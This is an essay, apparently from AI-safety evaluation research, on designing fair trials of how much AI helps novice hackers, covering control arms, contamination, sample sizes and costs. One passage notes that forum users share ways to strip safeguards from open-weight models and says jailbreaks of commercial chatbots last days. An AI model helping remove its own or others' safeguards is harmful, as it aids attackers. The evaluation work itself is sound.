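Researchers have run experiments that gave all their human attackers the same equipment, for reasons unrelated to AI. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) describes three, run between July 2024 and March 2025 with 19 or 20 skilled attackers each. They were part of GAMBiT, an IARPA-funded project that investigates whether defenders can exploit attackers' mental biases. Participants spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network, and everyone started from the same Kali virtual machine (a computer simulated in software).

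Both arms of an AI trial should start from copies of the same machine image, a file containing the operating system and everything installed on it. If the treatment arm's AI agent comes with its own scanners or scripts, the control arm needs those programs too, in a form that a person can run.

A published list of the control arm's tools should include version numbers and the date of the exploit collection. Meta's volunteers used a machine that Hack The Box updates every month, so outsiders can no longer be sure what it contained. Publishing the machine image would be better still, because another team could then repeat the trial with exactly the same tools.

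People with the same tools can differ greatly in how well they know them. Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, analysed 33 GAMBiT participants and found large differences in activity that psychological tests did not explain. They suggest familiarity with the tools as one possible cause. Training participants equally won't remove such differences, but it stops the experimenter from adding to them.

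Equal training is hard to arrange because AI users have to learn the AI as well as the tools. If everyone has two hours and AI users spend one of them practising with the chatbot, the control arm gets twice as much training on the tools. If AI users get an extra hour, they have more training overall. A reasonable compromise is to give everyone the same hour on the tools, then a second hour in which AI users practise with the AI and controls practise finding answers in documentation and search engines. Training should also be short in a trial of novices, because participants would no longer be novices after a week's course.

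Both arms need the same working time and breaks, since long sessions may change how people behave. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) describes a participant who fell for more of the researchers' psychological triggers towards the end of the 16-hour experiment. Time pressure, frustration and fatigue could explain this, but the participant may not have come across the triggers earlier.

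Even if both arms get equal time, they may not make equal effort. People who volunteer for an AI study and then learn that they won't get the AI may be disappointed and stop trying, which would make AI look more useful than it is. Aguirre and colleagues think that AI helped RAND's novices partly by motivating them to continue. That motivation is a real effect of AI, since attackers could benefit from it too, but disappointment at being assigned to the control arm occurs only in the experiment. Paying both arms a bonus for each completed step would help, as would letting the control group use the AI on other exercises afterwards.

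Experimenters should group people by skill and then assign them to arms at random within each group, which is called stratified randomisation. Suppose 16 of 80 participants are much stronger than the rest. If the experimenter splits all 80 at random into two arms of 40, there is about a one-in-six chance that one arm gets at least 11 of the 16. If the strong participants succeed 60% of the time and the others 10%, an 11–5 split gives expected success rates of 23.75% and 16.25%, a difference of 7.5 points before AI has any effect. Stratifying gives each arm eight strong participants. A short practical test is probably a better basis for grouping people than their own description of their skill.

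Kim and colleagues took their 17 controls from the second GAMBiT experiment and their 16 treated participants from the third, so the control arm is in effect a historical control. GAMBiT is therefore not a good example to follow for this step.

**Logging.** The GAMBiT researchers recorded terminal commands, keystrokes, network traffic and the attackers' own notes. In an AI trial, such records show how far each person got, whether a control participant pasted code from elsewhere and whether AI users followed the AI's advice. They can't show that someone used a chatbot on a phone, so the room or video call also needs supervision.

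In GAMBiT, the 33 participants were skilled and had a full Kali machine for 16 hours, but the network alerts showed only three of them copying data out of the network. The researchers labeled the alerts with a language model, which may have missed some cases. Even so, an exercise that few skilled attackers finish in two days is likely to produce a floor effect among novices.

### Four groups of people and a script

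A trial that gives both arms the toolkit can't show what AI adds for someone who has only a browser, or how much the toolkit helps without AI. Measuring both requires the four groups from the earlier two-by-two example: browser only, browser and AI, browser and toolkit, and all three. A scripted pipeline built from the same tools and run on the same exercises gives a fifth result without recruiting more participants.

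| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Toolkit and AI, minus toolkit only | Uplift for an attacker who already has hacking tools |
| Browser and AI, minus browser only | Uplift for someone who starts with nothing, including any help with finding and installing tools |
| Toolkit only, minus browser only | How much free hacking software helps without AI |
| Toolkit and AI, minus browser and AI | Whether a prepared toolkit still matters once someone has AI |
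| AI's gain with the toolkit, minus its gain without | Whether the toolkit makes AI more or less useful |
| Toolkit only, minus pipeline | Whether a novice's own decisions improve on a fixed script |
| Toolkit and AI, minus pipeline | Whether a novice with AI does better than automation that needs no skill |

The browser groups need a rule about downloads. If participants may install whatever they find, some will install Kali or its individual tools, and the comparison will include the effort of finding them, which is realistic for someone starting from nothing. Forbidding downloads gives a purer comparison with a person who has no tools, but few determined attackers are that limited.

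The pipeline should run on the same machine image that the toolkit groups use, so that the only difference between the pipeline and a novice with the toolkit is who or what decides which tool to run.

Experimenters who can't run all the groups should choose according to the threat. If the attacker already has the tools, experimenters can answer the main questions with the two toolkit groups and the pipeline, and can drop the browser groups. If the concern is that AI will turn ordinary people into attackers, the browser groups matter more, but experimenters should still keep the toolkit-only group to separate the effect of the tools from that of the AI.

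An agent that works by itself makes the groups harder to tell apart because it may download whatever tools it needs. A novice given only a browser and the agent would then soon have a toolkit as well, so comparing the two AI groups would mostly show whether the agent can get its own tools.

### AI reaches the control arm anyway

Control participants can still get AI help when ChatGPT is blocked on their computers. Statisticians call it contamination when some controls receive the treatment. In 2026 there are several other ways to get AI help, most of which barely existed when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

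Search summaries and AI-written web pages are the most familiar ways for AI help to reach a control group. A novice who looks for human advice on a forum may also find a chatbot's answer. Some of the forum members Hughes and colleagues studied post long AI-written explanations of basic security concepts to improve their reputation.

AI help can also reach the control arm through its software. Code editors such as Cursor and VS Code can write code with a language model, and some products for penetration testers, such as WhiteRabbitNeo, are themselves AI models. Anyone preparing a machine image for a control arm therefore needs to check every program for features that call a model. Even a plain script may have been written with AI help, because forum members now advertise simple tools they made that way. With a fixed tool list and dated versions, readers can at least see what the control arm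 had.

Contamination makes uplift look smaller. Suppose that AI raises success from 20% to 38%, and that a quarter of the control arm gets the full benefit of AI by some other route. The control arm's success rate rises to 24.5%, and the measured uplift falls from 18 percentage points to 13.5. The trial now needs about 182 people per arm to detect the uplift, instead of 96.

Experimenters can either block AI as thoroughly as possible or let the control group use whatever people really use. Blocking follows OpenAI's wording, "without access to frontier AI", but it doesn't make participants equivalent to people in 2021. By 2026, AI help with programming had become normal on the forums that focus less on code, and some members worried that relying on it was weakening their skills. If they are right, people who lose their usual AI assistant for a day may do worse than similar people would have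 done before chatbots existed, and the trial would overstate uplift.

Letting the control arm use AI is more realistic, but it makes the arm hard to describe or repeat, because one person might use only AI search summaries while another pays for a leading model. A difference of zero would then mean only that the model under test adds nothing to the AI people already have. A reader could easily mistake that for evidence that AI doesn't help hackers.

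A better design might keep the blocked control arm and add a group that uses one older model. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, would be the best choice because its developer can't change it during the trial. Forum members already share ways to remove the safeguards from such models, partly because a method that works on a downloaded model keeps working, while methods for getting round the safeguards of the main commercial chatbots usually last a few days or a week. Comparing the group using the latest model with the older-model group would show what the latest model adds, and comparing it with the blocked group would show what AI adds in total.

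The main analysis should include control participants who secretly use a chatbot, and count them in their randomly assigned group. These participants may be more determined than the others, or more stuck, so removing them would make the arms differ in ways other than AI access. Researchers can report a second analysis without them to show how much the result changes.

### Forty people per arm can detect only very large effects

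The number of people a trial needs depends on the success rates that the experimenter wants to tell apart. For two groups of equal size in which each person either succeeds or fails, a standard approximation is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from testing for a difference in either direction at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power.

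Novices in RAND's trial gained 18 percentage points on the easiest chain. If the control arm's success rate is 20% and AI raises it to 38%, a trial needs about 7.85 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.38 × 0.62) / 0.18² ≈ 96 people per arm. Achieving the same power in each of two skill tiers would take about 384 people in total.

A trial with 40 people per arm, the size estimated earlier for RAND's novices, has 80% power only for a gain of about 28 points, from 20% to 48%. It would detect an 18-point gain only about 44% of the time. The observed difference would have to be about 20 points to reach statistical significance, so a significant result would always overstate a true gain of 18. Aguirre and colleagues found generally insignificant effects on completion, which a trial of this size could easily produce even if the AI helped a lot.

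A fair control arm makes the problem worse. The table uses the invented success rates from the earlier two-by-two example.

| Comparison | Success rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Browser only against toolkit and AI | 5% and 35% | 24 |
| Browser only against toolkit only | 5% and 20% | 73 |
| Toolkit only against toolkit and AI | 20% and 35% | 136 |
| Browser only against browser and AI | 5% and 15% | 138 |
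| AI's gain with the toolkit against its gain without | 15 points and 10 points | About 1,770 |

An experimenter who gives tools only to the AI arm can get a significant result with fewer than 50 people in total. Giving both arms the toolkit takes more than five times as many, because the gain left to measure is half as large. Experimenters with small budgets therefore have a reason to choose the weaker design, so a striking result from a small trial with an unequipped control arm should be treated with caution. The last row shows that a four-group trial is very unlikely to detect a modest interaction between AI and tools, though it could detect a very large one.

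Trials also lose participants. Of the 97 volunteers eligible for Meta's study, 62 completed it. At that rate, an experimenter would need about 150 eligible volunteers per arm for 96 to finish. Kim and colleagues kept 33 GAMBiT participants and excluded 31 because of incomplete data and changes to the design. Experimenters should count people who drop out after random assignment as failures, or at least report them in the results, because frustrated control participants may be the most likely to leave.

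### What a larger trial would cost, and how to do more with a small one

Suppose each person is paid an invented rate of 50 dollars an hour for eight hours of work and two hours of training. Paying 192 people, 96 in each of two arms, would cost 96,000 dollars. The full design, with four groups of 138, would cost 276,000 dollars. Paying 192 professionals 2,000 dollars each, as Lin and colleagues paid their testers, would cost 384,000 dollars. Staff, supervision and building the exercises would cost extra.

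A larger trial also takes longer, and its AI models may be out of date before the results appear, as RAND's were. Experimenters may therefore prefer a small, quick trial if they get as much information from it as they can.

A trial can detect smaller gains if it scores each phase of an attack instead of only the final result. If 40 people per arm each attempt four phases, each arm provides 160 results. These carry less information than results from 160 separate people, because someone who does well on one phase tends to do well on the next. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of results by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of results per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With four phases and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 2.5, so the 160 results are equivalent to about 64 independent ones. If the control arm succeeds 20% of the time, the smallest gain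 the trial can reliably detect falls from about 28 percentage points to about 22.

The improvement would be smaller in a strict attack chain, where a person who fails the first phase never reaches the second, so the results are more closely linked. Researchers should also report completed attacks, since help with the early phases may not lead to more break-ins. When scoring each phase, they should count everyone who started.

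Another option is Bayesian analysis, which combines a starting assumption with the data to estimate the probability of different effect sizes. Suppose that 8 of 40 controls and 15 of 40 AI users succeed. An ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.08, which many readers would take to mean that AI made no difference. A Bayesian analysis that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely gives about a 96% probability that AI helps and about a 75% probability that it adds at least 10 percentage points. Those figures are more useful to someone deciding on safeguards than the word "insignificant". But the Bayesian analysis doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and the 95% range for the gain still runs from about −2 to 36 points.

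With so few people, the starting assumption can matter a lot, so researchers should publish it before the trial and show how the answer changes under a more sceptical one. They can also use evidence from earlier trials to set it, though that works better for the control arm than for the AI users. People with the same Kali image and no AI should perform similarly on the same exercises from year to year, provided that recruitment and contamination haven't changed much. Results from people who used a 2024 chatbot are a poor guide to what an agent can do for people in 2026.

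Several teams could also share the work. RAND recommends that researchers standardise benchmarks for cyber uplift and develop tools to collect and analyse the data. If three teams used the same machine image, exercises, hours and AI model, and each recruited 32 people per arm, together they would have the 96 per arm needed to detect an 18-point gain. Each team would still need its own randomly assigned control arm, so that differences between the teams' participants aren't mistaken for effects of AI.
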